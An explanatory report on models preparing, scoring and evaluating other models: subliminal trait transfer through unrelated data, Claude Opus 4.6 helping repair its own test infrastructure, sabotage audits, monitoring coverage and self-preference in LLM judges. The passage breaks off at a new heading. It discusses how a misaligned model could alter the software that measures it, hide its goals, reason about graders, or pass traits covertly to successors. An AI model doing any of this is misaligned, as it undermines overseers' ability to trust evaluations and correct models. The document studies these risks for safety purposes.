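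Qwen3's largest base model beat the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on every reported benchmark. The Qwen3 model also had about twice as much training data and a different architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of text from earlier models.

Nvidia gives much of this work to another developer's models. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Qwen3 models summarised 5.4 million legal texts, wrote factual questions from Wikipedia-based articles and rephrased other questions. For questions about United States federal regulations, a Qwen3 model also checked whether the answers were correct. When staff added the legal datasets to a trial run, average accuracy on the LegalBench tests rose from 64.6% to 74.7%. Nvidia's new model comes from a different family than the models that prepared its data, but if Qwen3 both writes the questions and marks the answers, those two steps are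 not independent of each other.

### DataComp-LM and the human raters

A developer can judge a filter by asking people whether it keeps good documents, or by training a model on what it keeps. DataComp-LM, a 2024 benchmark, made the second approach systematic. Participants chose a scale, then filtered a common pool of web text or mixed in other sources. They trained a model on the resulting data with a fixed recipe and tested it on 53 tasks. Because the recipe was fixed, they could attribute differences in scores mainly to the data.

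The DataComp-LM team built a filter with fastText, a small classifier that represents a text by averaging numbers attached to its words and short phrases. As examples of good text, the team used OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers largely from earlier language models, and posts from ELI5, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. It used ordinary web pages as examples of poor text. Nobody had to label pages by hand, but the filter's standard for good text came partly from the writing of earlier models.

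The team also asked people to rate a sample of documents and measured how well different filters agreed with them. Agreement with the raters did not reliably predict how well models performed after training on the filtered text. A developer who chose the filter that agreed most with the raters could therefore have ended up with a model that scored lower on the benchmarks.

The study does not show that people would have chosen worse data. People cannot rate enough documents to train a large language model, so the study compared automatic filters that matched human opinion to different degrees. It did not compare a machine-selected collection with one selected entirely by people. Raters also judge one document at a time, whereas a model's performance depends on the whole collection. A hundred excellent articles on the same event may be less useful than ten of them plus ninety plainer pages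 on other subjects.

Which selection method appears best also depends on how the resulting models are measured. *QuRating* (2024) compared several ways of selecting text by quality. Selecting for writing style gave the best perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, but did not substantially improve performance on benchmark tasks. Selecting text rich in facts and trivia improved performance on eight tasks by an average of 1.3%.

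*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) identifies a likely weakness in the DataComp-LM filter. It argues that fastText may have learned to treat news articles and other text outside the question-and-answer format as low quality because its good examples were mostly questions and answers. The paper promotes a rival method, so its authors had reason to look for faults, but the explanation is plausible. If it is correct, some of the filter's disagreements with human raters were the filter's mistakes, and a benchmark made up largely of questions would reveal few of them.

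Filters and datasets have improved since 2024. *Physics of Language Models* cites tests in which Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens from each of three collections. Training on Nvidia's own partly rewritten Nemotron-CC gave an average score of 60.1 on ten tasks, against 57.0 for the DataComp-LM collection and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu, a set of pages that a classifier selected for educational value. The choice of data evidently matters, but these figures do not show how much of Nemotron-CC's lead came from better filtering and how much from rewriting.

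Benchmark scores can also rise because the training data resembles the benchmark. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia generated new questions that imitated the structure, difficulty and answer format of existing tests without copying their questions. In a trial run, this data raised the score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9, while the average mathematics score rose only from 87.6 to 87.9. The model may have learned more science, or it may have become better at applying what it already knew to questions in that format. Repeating the same test would not show which happened, but a practical task in a different format might.

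A second automatic scorer can help check the first, provided the two do not share the same biases. *Judging Quality Across Languages* reports that the scores of three models had a rank correlation of 0.83 with one another, and takes this as a sign that all three rank documents reliably. Shared mistakes would also raise the correlation, so the study's separate comparison with human ratings is better evidence. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a training collection written entirely by models. Its developers worried that their main scorer might just be rewarding an encyclopaedic style, so they tried the FineWeb-Edu classifier on 100 English documents from each of several collections. SYNTH averaged 2.23 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 1.72 for Nemotron-CC. But a classifier that looks for educational value may reward encyclopaedic prose for the same reasons, so the two scorers'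 agreement is weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, an influence that is harder to see in training data than a misplaced advertisement or a wrong answer. They found that a model with a particular trait (the teacher) could pass it to another model (the student) through data unrelated to the trait. One teacher was told to be obsessed with cats and wrote sequences of numbers. A student trained on such sequences could begin to name cats as its favourite animal.

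van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with small models that anyone can download. For each trait, they instructed a model to love an animal and asked it to continue sequences of numbers between 0 and 999. It wrote 30,000 continuations. A filter rejected anything that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 examples. They then trained a student that started from the same weights as the teacher but had no instruction about animals.

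Training on numbers might change a model's favourite animal even without a hidden signal. The researchers therefore trained a control student in the same way on number sequences from a model with no special instruction. They repeated each training run with five random seeds and asked both kinds of student neutral questions about their preferences.

The experiment confirmed the main effect in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers then extended it to actors and politicians. In one case, the student of the Trump-loving teacher named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. The effect also appeared, usually more weakly, when teachers wrote chess moves instead of numbers.

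The results varied by animal and by model. Qwen students trained on data from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. Google's Gemma3-4B showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Mistral's Ministral-8B showed almost none. In the animal experiments, the share of valid answers from Qwen students also fell from about 99% to about 50%, so the training affected more than their choice of animal. The researchers used a Llama model to classify the answers because a judge from one of the tested families might have been biased towards its own family.

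The transfer grew stronger as the researchers shortened the teacher's numbers from three digits to two and then to one. They had expected it to weaken, because the teacher had fewer numbers to choose from. Nobody has yet explained which features of a task determine how strong the transfer is.

Other follow-up studies showed that more kinds of data can carry a trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that traits transferred in eight new training tasks, again with large differences between traits. In a summarising task, the student almost always picked up a preference for whales but never one for giraffes. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that traits can pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, even when the text opposes the trait. This matters for pre-training because developers now use models to paraphrase documents on a very large scale.

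*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect arises from LoRA, a training method that saves computation by keeping a model's original weights fixed and adjusting small additional matrices. Van der Weijden and colleagues used LoRA for all their students, so their results cannot show whether the effect occurs without it. The original experiments with GPT models used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service worked, and researchers can no longer use it to repeat the experiments. If the paper is right, the danger would be smaller when developers train all of a model's weights, as in pre-training, but would remain wherever they use LoRA.

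The original study also reported the transfer of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. The reproduction tested only preferences for animals and people, so it strengthens the evidence that hidden transfer occurs but does not independently confirm this more dangerous kind.

### Why shared starting weights matter

A simple calculation shows how unrelated data can move a student towards its teacher. Let $\theta_0$ be the student's starting weights and $\theta_0+\delta$ the teacher's weights, where $\delta$ is a small change that gives the teacher the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by approximately $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights.

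Suppose the student takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, by reducing the squared difference between them. With a step size $\eta$, its weights change by

$$\Delta=\eta J^{\mathsf T}J\delta.$$

The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

$$\delta^{\mathsf T}\Delta=\eta\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\geq 0.$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student's weights further from the teacher's, and it moves them closer if the outputs differ at all. The calculation holds whether the input is about animals or numbers.

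The same guarantee does not apply if the student starts from unrelated weights. The student can still learn to imitate the teacher's outputs, but its weights may have to change in a completely different direction. Number sequences that give one network a preference for cats may therefore have no such effect on another.

The calculation gives the direction in which the student moves, but not how far it moves or whether the trait becomes visible. It also assumes that the student copies numerical outputs from a teacher with slightly altered weights. In the reproduction, the teacher had the same weights as the student plus a written instruction, and the student was trained only on samples of text. The calculation helps explain the role of shared weights, but it does not predict the exceptions that van der Weijden and colleagues found.

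### Reading the data and testing another family

Reading the data is a weak check when the signal has no meaning to a human reader. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the number sequences of a panda-loving teacher model from those of a control model. Its AUC was 0.53, which means that, given one sequence of each kind, it would score the panda-lover's higher 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both models favoured the same recognisable numbers, such as 123 and 678, and no particular number seemed to carry the preference.

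A very weak signal can become clear across a large dataset. If the 0.53 reflects a real difference, and the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width, the two sets' average scores differ by about 0.11 standard deviations. With 10,000 sequences from each set, the averages would be about 7.5 standard errors apart. A developer could detect this gap, but only with a clean dataset for comparison. Even then, the developer would know only that the sets differed, not what a student would learn from them.

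Training students on suspect data and testing their behaviour can help show whether a reader could find the trait in the text. Suppose a developer trains one student from the teacher's family and one from another family on the same data, with a control student for each. If only the student from the teacher's family acquires the trait, the signal probably depends on shared weights, and reading the data is unlikely to reveal it. If both acquire the trait, the text may express it in a way many models can recognise, and a careful reader or a search for related words has a better chance of finding it.

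*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* summarises an experiment by Draganov and colleagues that fits the second possibility. Traits passed through natural language between different base models, but the filtered text still contained associations with those traits. Starting from different weights therefore does not protect a student model from everything its teacher writes.

The student from another family is useful mainly as a comparison. If it shows no change, the data could still affect a model that shares the teacher's weights. The student may also be like Ministral, which hardly responded even to a teacher with its own weights. A developer would first have to show that the chosen student can pick up traits from a teacher in its own family. The developer must also test for the right trait, since a test of favourite animals would miss a tendency to write insecure code.

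Qwen3's pre-training presumably began from new random weights, so Qwen2.5's text is less likely to have influenced it through this hidden route. Later in post-training, however, Qwen3 learned from solutions it had written at the previous stage, which could have preserved any unwanted trait it already had. A similar loop could undo a human correction. If a developer removes a fault from one copy of a model and then trains that copy on text from an uncorrected copy, the fault might return through examples that look harmless. Testing the corrected model again after that training would be a better safeguard than reading the examples.

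## Claude Opus 4.6 and the tests it helped to repair

Testing a finished model should catch flaws that it picked up in training, but developers now rely on models for the testing too. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff, working under time pressure, had used a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, extensively to debug the infrastructure for that model's own tests, fix problems and analyse results. The disclosure appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its test results.

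Evaluation infrastructure is the software that gives a model its tasks, runs its answers, scores them and totals the results. A repair to this software can change a score without anyone intending it. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 20 of them crash because a server runs out of memory, and the model solves 60 of the other 80. If the repaired program counts crashed tasks as failures, the score is 60%. If it leaves them out, the score is 75%. If the developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 70%, a one-line difference in the code determines whether they apply. Either way, the person who asked for the repair sees a program that no longer crashes.

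Anthropic named the more serious risk that a misaligned model could influence the software that measures its own capabilities. It added that teams in a hurry might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

Anthropic thought the risk was not significant with Opus 4.6, for two reasons. It believed its current training methods were unlikely to give a model dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, meaning harmful goals that the model pursues consistently across many situations. It had also found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

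The lack of evidence comes largely from tests, so it offers limited reassurance about tampering with tests. A model that could alter its results might also remove the signs of its goals. The circularity of this argument depends on which software Opus 4.6 repaired, which Anthropic did not specify in its disclosure. Anthropic mentioned infrastructure for measuring capabilities, but the evidence about goals came mainly from a separate alignment assessment, which examines how a model behaves. If the two kinds of test shared no repaired software, most of the circularity disappears.

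The argument about training methods depends less on the tests of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the model supports it with three points. Similar earlier models had shown no warning signs in wide use. The training tasks seemed too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. When researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, they found it hard to produce one that consistently pursued a hidden goal and did not readily confess it.

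Claude also contributed to this argument. To check that the training tasks were narrow, staff gave Opus 4.5 the full training code and asked it to rate each task environment from 0 to 100 for how strongly it might encourage power-seeking or attempts to reshape the world. No environment scored above 18, excluding a small minority on which the grader failed to run. The experiments with deliberately misaligned models are more independent evidence, but they mainly used older and weaker models.

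One important decision would have been hard to corrupt through the test software. Anthropic's policy requires further safeguards for a model that can fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 scored so well on the automated tests for this ability that the tests could no longer rule it out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its general impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought Opus 4.6 could do the job with the supporting software available then or soon. A faulty repair would have been dangerous if it had lowered the scores, but they were already high. The drawback was that a major safety decision now depended heavily on the opinions of 16 employees.

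OpenAI presented a similar use of a model as an achievement when it announced the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, also in February 2026. It described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model to be "instrumental in creating itself". The team had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. An early version and the finished model come from the same training run, so they are likely to share flaws, and the early version may fail to flag a result that should worry its developers. The same risk arises when Opus 4.6 analyses its own results, whereas a different model has at least some chance of interpreting them differently.

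### Why Anthropic trusted Opus 4.5 as an evaluator

Anthropic did use different models for much of the alignment assessment. Its main tool was an automated behavioural audit, in which one model puts the tested model in simulated situations and a model judge scores its behaviour. Opus 4.5 and earlier Claude models did this work for Opus 4.6. Anthropic trusted them mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing their output. Opus 4.5's consistently good behaviour in real use gave Anthropic some further assurance that the model was unlikely to have subtly sabotaged the audits.

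Staff read transcripts from the audit and from the monitoring of reinforcement learning, and chose a substantial minority of them by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. They found few important problems that the scoring models had missed. But their coverage was uneven, and for one model-graded test of sabotage ability they read only a small handful of transcripts.

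A rough calculation shows how much such reading can establish. Suppose people spend 48 hours on it and need five minutes per transcript, so that they read 576, and that a third of these, 192, are a random sample. If they find no serious fault that the model judge missed, they can be 95% confident that it misses one in fewer than about 1.6% of transcripts, because

$$(1-0.0155)^{192}\approx 0.05.$$

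Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, describes an audit of about 2,600 sessions. A miss rate of 1.6% would leave a fault unnoticed in about 40 of them. Human reading on this scale can therefore show that a judge is not missing common problems, but it provides little evidence about rare ones.

Planting faults tests an evaluator more directly, because the researchers know what it should find. Anthropic describes several such exercises. In one, staff instructed Claude models to show particular odd behaviours, and the automated audit found 7 out of 10 without human help. With only ten cases, the true detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 35% and 93%. In another, researchers trained four variants of Claude Sonnet 4 to be subtly misaligned, and the audit rated all four as less aligned than ordinary versions. A person working with an auditing agent also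 identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic, without wrongly flagging two harmless ones.

These results support the method, but Anthropic had not fully repeated the exercises on its most capable models, where problems are also most likely to go undetected. Running more sessions with Claude judges would not help detect behaviours that Claude models tend to overlook.

Opus 4.5 had behaved well in ordinary use by many people, and outside researchers had looked for signs of misalignment in it. This record makes deliberate sabotage of the audits less likely, which is all that Anthropic claimed. It does not show that Opus 4.5 was an accurate judge. Users will notice a wrong total in a spreadsheet, but ordinary use rarely reveals that a model is too lenient when it grades another model's behaviour.

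### How trust passes from one model to the next

Anthropic trusted Opus 4.5's scores partly because Opus 4.5 had behaved well, and it expected Opus 4.6 to behave well partly because the two models were similar. Once Opus 4.6 has a good record, it can help to evaluate a later model. Errors can accumulate over these steps even if each one is reasonable.

Suppose that in each generation there is a 2% chance of a new flaw that nobody notices, and that every later generation inherits it. The figure is invented, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The chance that a generation adds no such flaw is 0.98, so after ten generations the chance that the models carry at least one is

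$$1-0.98^{10}\approx 0.18.$$

An evaluator that is 98% reliable at each generation leaves an 18% chance of a flaw after 10 generations and a 33% chance after 20.

The calculation assumes that nobody finds a flaw once a generation has inherited it. Even a mediocre independent check changes the outcome a great deal. Let an outside team examine every generation and find half of any flaws present, old or new, which the developer then removes. If $q$ is the chance that one generation carries a flaw after this check, the chance for the next is

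$$q_{\text{next}}=\tfrac12\left[q+0.02(1-q)\right].$$

This chance settles just below 2%, however long the chain is. The check works because each repetition can catch old flaws that earlier ones missed. If the outside team uses the same method every year and that method cannot detect a certain kind of flaw, the chance of that kind of flaw keeps growing.

Anthropic wrote that nobody could use its argument from earlier models to declare all of its future models safe, because the argument depended on long experience with a similar and not much weaker predecessor. It also set conditions under which the argument would no longer apply, one of which was a new model with at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes as the previous one, or a pre-training improvement equivalent to five times the computing power.

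This rule guards against a single large jump, but not against a series of smaller ones. Three successive models could each use four times as much reinforcement learning as the one before without breaking the rule, yet the third would use 64 times as much as the model that preceded the first.

Traits can also pass from one model to another through training. Early in its training, Opus 4.6 learned from transcripts produced by earlier Claude models, which had learned in the same way from still earlier ones. The chain went back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. Anthropic says that it does not directly train its models to make their reasoning look a particular way, and that these transcripts are the main indirect incentive it knows of. The people and models that check Claude often read its reasoning, so a pressure that Anthropic no longer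 applies directly may still faintly affect the evidence they see.

In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark raises the prospect of each version of Claude eventually building the next without people. If that happens, people will no longer do the reading that Anthropic said was the primary basis for its trust.

### More code than people can read

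In February 2026, Anthropic required a person to review code before it entered the company's shared codebases. A model based on Opus 4.5 also looked for common errors, security weaknesses and differences between what a change was supposed to do and what it did. The model could comment on a change but not block it. Research code entered the main codebase less consistently, so a hurried repair to an evaluation script may have received less scrutiny than a change to production software.

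Engineers are merging eight times as much code as in 2024, so each line would get an eighth of the attention if people spent the same time reviewing. Anthropic's look back at past incidents suggested that the Claude reviewer catches a third of the bugs that people miss, which is not enough to close this gap. If faults per line stayed the same and people kept catching the same share of them, eight times as many faults would get past human reviewers. Catching a third of those would still leave 5.3 times the original number. The true increase is probably smaller, since lines of code overstate the amount of useful work, and faults per line may have fallen.

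A model reviewer can also make people less careful. If people miss 10% of faults and Claude catches a third of those, 6.7% get through. But if people read less closely because they know Claude will also look, and miss 20%, then 13.3% get through, which is worse than the 10% that careful people would miss alone. In this example, Claude's review reduces the faults that get through only if people miss less than 15%. Counting only the faults Claude catches would not reveal the problem, because less careful people leave more for it to catch.

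Some evidence suggests that people do relax their checks. Anthropic found that most of its users let Claude's coding agent make code changes and run simple commands without approving each one. When the agent did ask for approval, people tended to be less cautious because almost none of the requests they had seen were malicious.

The human share of monitoring also seems to have shrunk. Early in 2026, an automatic supervisor raised about 10,000 alarms a week about the coding agent's actions. Other models filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts, or one for every 500 alarms. In August, 50 of about 100,000 flagged transcripts reached a person, or one in 2,000. The two systems may have counted alarms differently, and more alarms can mean better coverage, but human reading did not grow as fast as the number of alarms.

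Other figures from Anthropic suggest that Claude's work has improved. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that staff were correcting or taking over from Claude less often, and that its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent did the job without needing correction.

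A more capable model would produce this trend, but so could less attentive users. If an engineer overlooks a mistake, the transcript contains no correction, and the judge may count the session as a success. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by having people re-examine a random sample of finished tasks some weeks later, without seeing the original verdicts. These reviewers would find at least some of the mistakes the first users missed.

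Automated review is still useful because it covers every change and isn't affected by fatigue. A company can easily add more Claude reviews, but careful human attention is scarce. It makes sense to use that attention where an error would be hard to discover later, and software that determines whether a model has passed its safety tests is a strong candidate.

### When a test also steers training

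Even a perfectly repaired test can mislead if the developer has used it to shape the model. The blogger nostalgebraist objects that a test used to steer training cannot also certify the result. Similarly, a teacher who gives a class the same practice paper until everybody passes can't tell from the results whether the pupils understand the subject or the lessons just concentrated on the questions in that paper.

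Suppose a developer discovers that a model misleads users in a certain test. Each change to the training has a 30% chance of removing the habit, a 10% chance of removing it only in situations like those in the test, and a 60% chance of doing nothing. The developer keeps trying until the model passes. The chance that the habit still exists elsewhere is then

$$\frac{0.10}{0.30+0.10}=25\%.$$

Running the same test again does not reduce this figure, because the model passes whether or not the habit remains. Suppose the developer has kept back a second test that would catch the remaining habit 80% of the time. If the model passes that test too, the chance that the habit remains falls to about 6%. But if the model fails and the developer uses the result to adjust the training again, the second test also begins to lose its value.

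Anthropic takes several precautions against a simpler problem, a model learning the content of its tests. It did not train Opus 4.6 on the data or scenarios from the alignment assessment. The audit generates new scenarios each time, and the public test sets contain marker text so that developers can exclude them from training. Anthropic did train the model on separate examples for behaviours such as flattering users, but not for the most serious kinds of sabotage. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic says that none of the evaluations shared tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs with the training.

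These measures are valuable but do not fully answer nostalgebraist's objection. A test's result can influence training even if the model never sees the test, because staff see the result and may act on it. Anthropic tested versions of both models throughout their development. It also used the same version of the behavioural audit for Opus 4.8 as for the earlier Mythos Preview, so staff already knew how previous models had scored on it.

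Andon Labs, an outside testing company, has models run a simulated shop in a test called Vending-Bench 2, and earlier Claude models had behaved badly in it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical essay on the website LessWrong, reports that Anthropic found that training aimed at business skills and at resisting hostile agents had contributed to misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.7, and removed that training. Opus 4.8 did not show the earlier bad behaviour in the test, but it also ran the shop less successfully.

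The improvement is probably real, because removing a suspected cause should have effects outside the test. The same improvement would be much weaker evidence if the model had been trained to behave well in simulated shops. But the shop is no longer an entirely fresh test of this problem. A different task with similar temptations, such as negotiating a contract or managing a budget, would better show how far the improvement extends.

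Developers need to look at test results during training, because otherwise they would find many faults only after release. It makes sense for them to use some tests freely during development and keep others for the end. Outsiders are well placed to hold the reserved tests, provided they reveal only the result and replace a test once the developer has learned from it.

### What critics objected to and what later system cards changed

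Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), described the model as "built with and mostly evaluated by Claude". Yaniv Golan argues in *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* that the system card exposes weaknesses in Anthropic's safety framework, but also considers the company more transparent than any other leading developer. Golan's essay deserves some caution because LessWrong's automatic filter rejected it under a rule against writing that relies on language models. Its point about transparency is still fair, since critics could discuss Opus 4.6's role in its own evaluation only because Anthropic had disclosed it.

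Anthropic in effect answered such concerns more fully in its risk report. It put the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6 at "very low but not negligible" and described the human reading, planted faults and monitoring on which it based that judgement. It also had METR review the report, including five passages that it left out of the public version.

Anthropic later corrected the Opus 4.6 card because its first check for leaked answers had missed 11 affected problems on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. An improved check found them. When staff blocked the leaks and reran the problems, the model still solved 8 of the 11, according to a later edition of the card. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the three lost answers amount to about 0.2 percentage points. The error was tiny, but it shows that a published score can be mismeasured without any bad intent on the model's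 part, and that a better check can find the mistake.

By May 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.8, the division of work had changed:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Running and scoring the behavioural audit | Opus 4.5 and earlier Claude models | Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 |
| Human reading | Dozens of hours on the evaluators' output | Over a hundred expert hours on the whole alignment assessment |
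| Reviewing the findings | An internal stress-testing team | Internal reviewers, plus Mythos Preview for the alignment section |
| Final judgement of risk | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Responsible Scaling Officer |

Using two models for the audit was an improvement. One was a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so it could press Opus 4.8 harder to misbehave. The other, Mythos Preview, was more capable overall than Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the two generally agreed, and that switching between them never reversed a significant difference between models. The LessWrong essay argues that their agreement may reflect shared assumptions, since both were Claude models. It also argues that some of Anthropic's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify, though it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

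Anthropic also tried using a model to check whether the company was reporting the results honestly. It gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many internal Slack discussions, including most of those about the assessment, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. This checked the reporting rather than the tests, but it addressed a weakness of system cards, since readers cannot see what the company chose to omit.

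Mythos Preview judged the draft broadly accurate and found no false statements. One of Anthropic's main worries was that Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated in its reasoning about how a grader would mark its work. According to the draft, this had not affected the model's outward behaviour, but Mythos Preview pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested whether the model behaved as it did in order to do well in training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements.

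The exercise also showed that a repeated check can easily lose its independence. Mythos Preview had reviewed the corresponding section for Opus 4.7. When it found that earlier review on Slack, it tended to write a very similar one instead of starting again, so staff had to tell it to avoid the old discussion. A reader who didn't know this might have taken the second review as confirmation of the first.

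The Opus 4.8 card has no separate section on whether the model helped to repair its own tests, so readers cannot tell from its headings whether the practice had grown, stopped or become too ordinary to mention. Future cards could make this much clearer with a short record of each repair to a safety test, listing which model wrote the change, who approved it, and the scores before and after.

Comparison with earlier models has partly replaced full assessment. Anthropic did not write a new comprehensive risk report for Opus 4.8, because it judged that the model's capabilities did not exceed those of Mythos Preview. The LessWrong essay objects that Opus 4.8 outperformed Mythos Preview on two biological evaluations, so a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger in ways that matter. Anthropic had considered those two results and discounted them, and it still ran new capability tests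 and a new alignment assessment.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, makes a similar argument. Anthropic had already assessed Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and it found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and saw no new concerning alignment properties. The comparison saves work and may well be right, but if Anthropic had missed a flaw in Fable 5, the same flaw in Opus 5 would not have counted as new.

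## Experiments on models that judge their own family

A Claude model that scores another Claude model can err for several reasons that look the same to an outside observer. Suppose a model writes a program with an outdated security setting, and a copy of the model approves it. The reviewer may favour the program because it resembles what the reviewer would have written, a tendency called self-preference. It may be more lenient because the program appears in the conversation as its own earlier work, which is self-attribution bias. Or both models may lack the knowledge that the setting is outdated, which makes their errors correlated.

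A remedy for one cause may not fix the others. For example, moving the review to a new conversation does not help a reviewer that does not know the right setting.

### Why early studies overstated self-preference

In early experiments, a model compared its own answer with another model's, and researchers counted how often it chose its own. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that models favoured their own news summaries, and that models better at recognising their own text favoured it more. Such a count cannot separate bias from merit, because an impartial judge would also choose a model's summaries 80% of the time if they were better 80% of the time.

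Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided this problem by using tasks with checkable answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. The researchers hid who had written each answer, and they showed each pair in both orders because the order can influence a judge. Since the answers were checkable, they could examine the pairs in which exactly one was right.

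Most of the self-preference in strong models was justified. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own solution. But when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose its own answer is right in 960 of 1,000 pairs, and it chooses that answer every time. If it also chooses its own answer in 34 of the other 40 pairs, 960 of those 994 choices are still correct. A judge can therefore be very accurate overall and still miss most of its own mistakes.

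A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to tell a good solution from a bad one, so it may vote for its own wrong answer more or less at random rather than because it favours itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* For each question on which the judge's answer was wrong or inferior, they looked for other models that had also done badly. They then compared how often the judge preferred its own bad answer to a better one with how often it preferred another model's bad answer to that same better one, and counted only the difference as self-preference.

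| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54% | 34% | +20 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU (general knowledge) | 62% | 43% | +19 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65% | 42% | +23 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 19% | 31% | −13 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | 67% | −18 points |

The percentages are average voting probabilities, and the third column is the difference between the other two. On one of the news collections that Panickssery's team had used, GPT-4 judged its own poor summaries more harshly than other models' poor summaries. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after the subtraction, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

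Results varied widely around the average. Larger models, which are the most likely to serve as judges, tended to keep more of their self-preference. Some of the figures also rest on little data. Qwen2.5-72B's MATH500 result comes from 20 examples because the model got so few problems wrong. If some of the control answers came from smaller models in the judge's own family, the subtraction would also have removed any preference for the family.

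A judge that prefers a wrong solution to a right one in half of such cases is a poor one for a developer to use, whatever the reason, but the reason affects what to do about it. A judge from another family should help if the first one favours its own style, but not if the problem is that the first cannot follow the mathematics and the second has the same weakness.

One simple remedy is to let the judge reason step by step before it votes, but researchers disagree about how well this works. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, and that models trained for long reasoning showed even less. Using their control, Roytburg and colleagues found the benefit inconsistent, and Qwen judges seemed to favour themselves more after reasoning.

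### Measuring family bias against human scores

A judge may also favour its relatives. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, tested this with 596 prompts and nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families. Every model answered every prompt, which gave 5,364 answers, and every model also scored the answers. Three trained people scored each answer for qualities such as helpfulness, completeness and factual correctness. The researchers then fitted an equation of this kind:

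$$\text{judge's score}=a+\beta\times\text{human score}+\gamma I_{\text{own}}+\lambda I_{\text{family}}+\text{error}.$$

$I_{\text{own}}$ is 1 for the judge's own answers and 0 for all others, and $I_{\text{family}}$ is 1 for answers from the judge's relatives. The constant $a$ allows for judges that are generally strict or lenient. The coefficient $\gamma$ is the bonus that the judge gives its own answers over unrelated models' answers that people rate equally, and $\lambda$ is the bonus it gives its relatives' answers.

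GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet inflated the scores of their own outputs, and the GPT and Claude judges also inflated the scores of other models in their families. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs too low, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. The inflation was small, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only about 0.02, roughly the size of the inflation, so the choice of judge could decide which ranked higher.

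The method depends on reliable human scores. All three people gave the same score 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha tends to be low when nearly every answer gets a high mark. Random errors in the human scores can create a false bonus for a judge's own answers. Suppose those answers are truly 0.05 better than the others, and 40% of the variation in human scores among comparable answers is noise. The equation then captures only 60% of the human scores' true effect, and the remaining $0.4\times0.05=0.02$ appears as self-preference.

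To guard against this, the researchers repeated the analysis with scores from models of an unrelated family instead of human scores, and the main pattern held. Family bias in the GPT and Claude judges is therefore probably real, though its exact size is less certain.

### The same work in a different conversation

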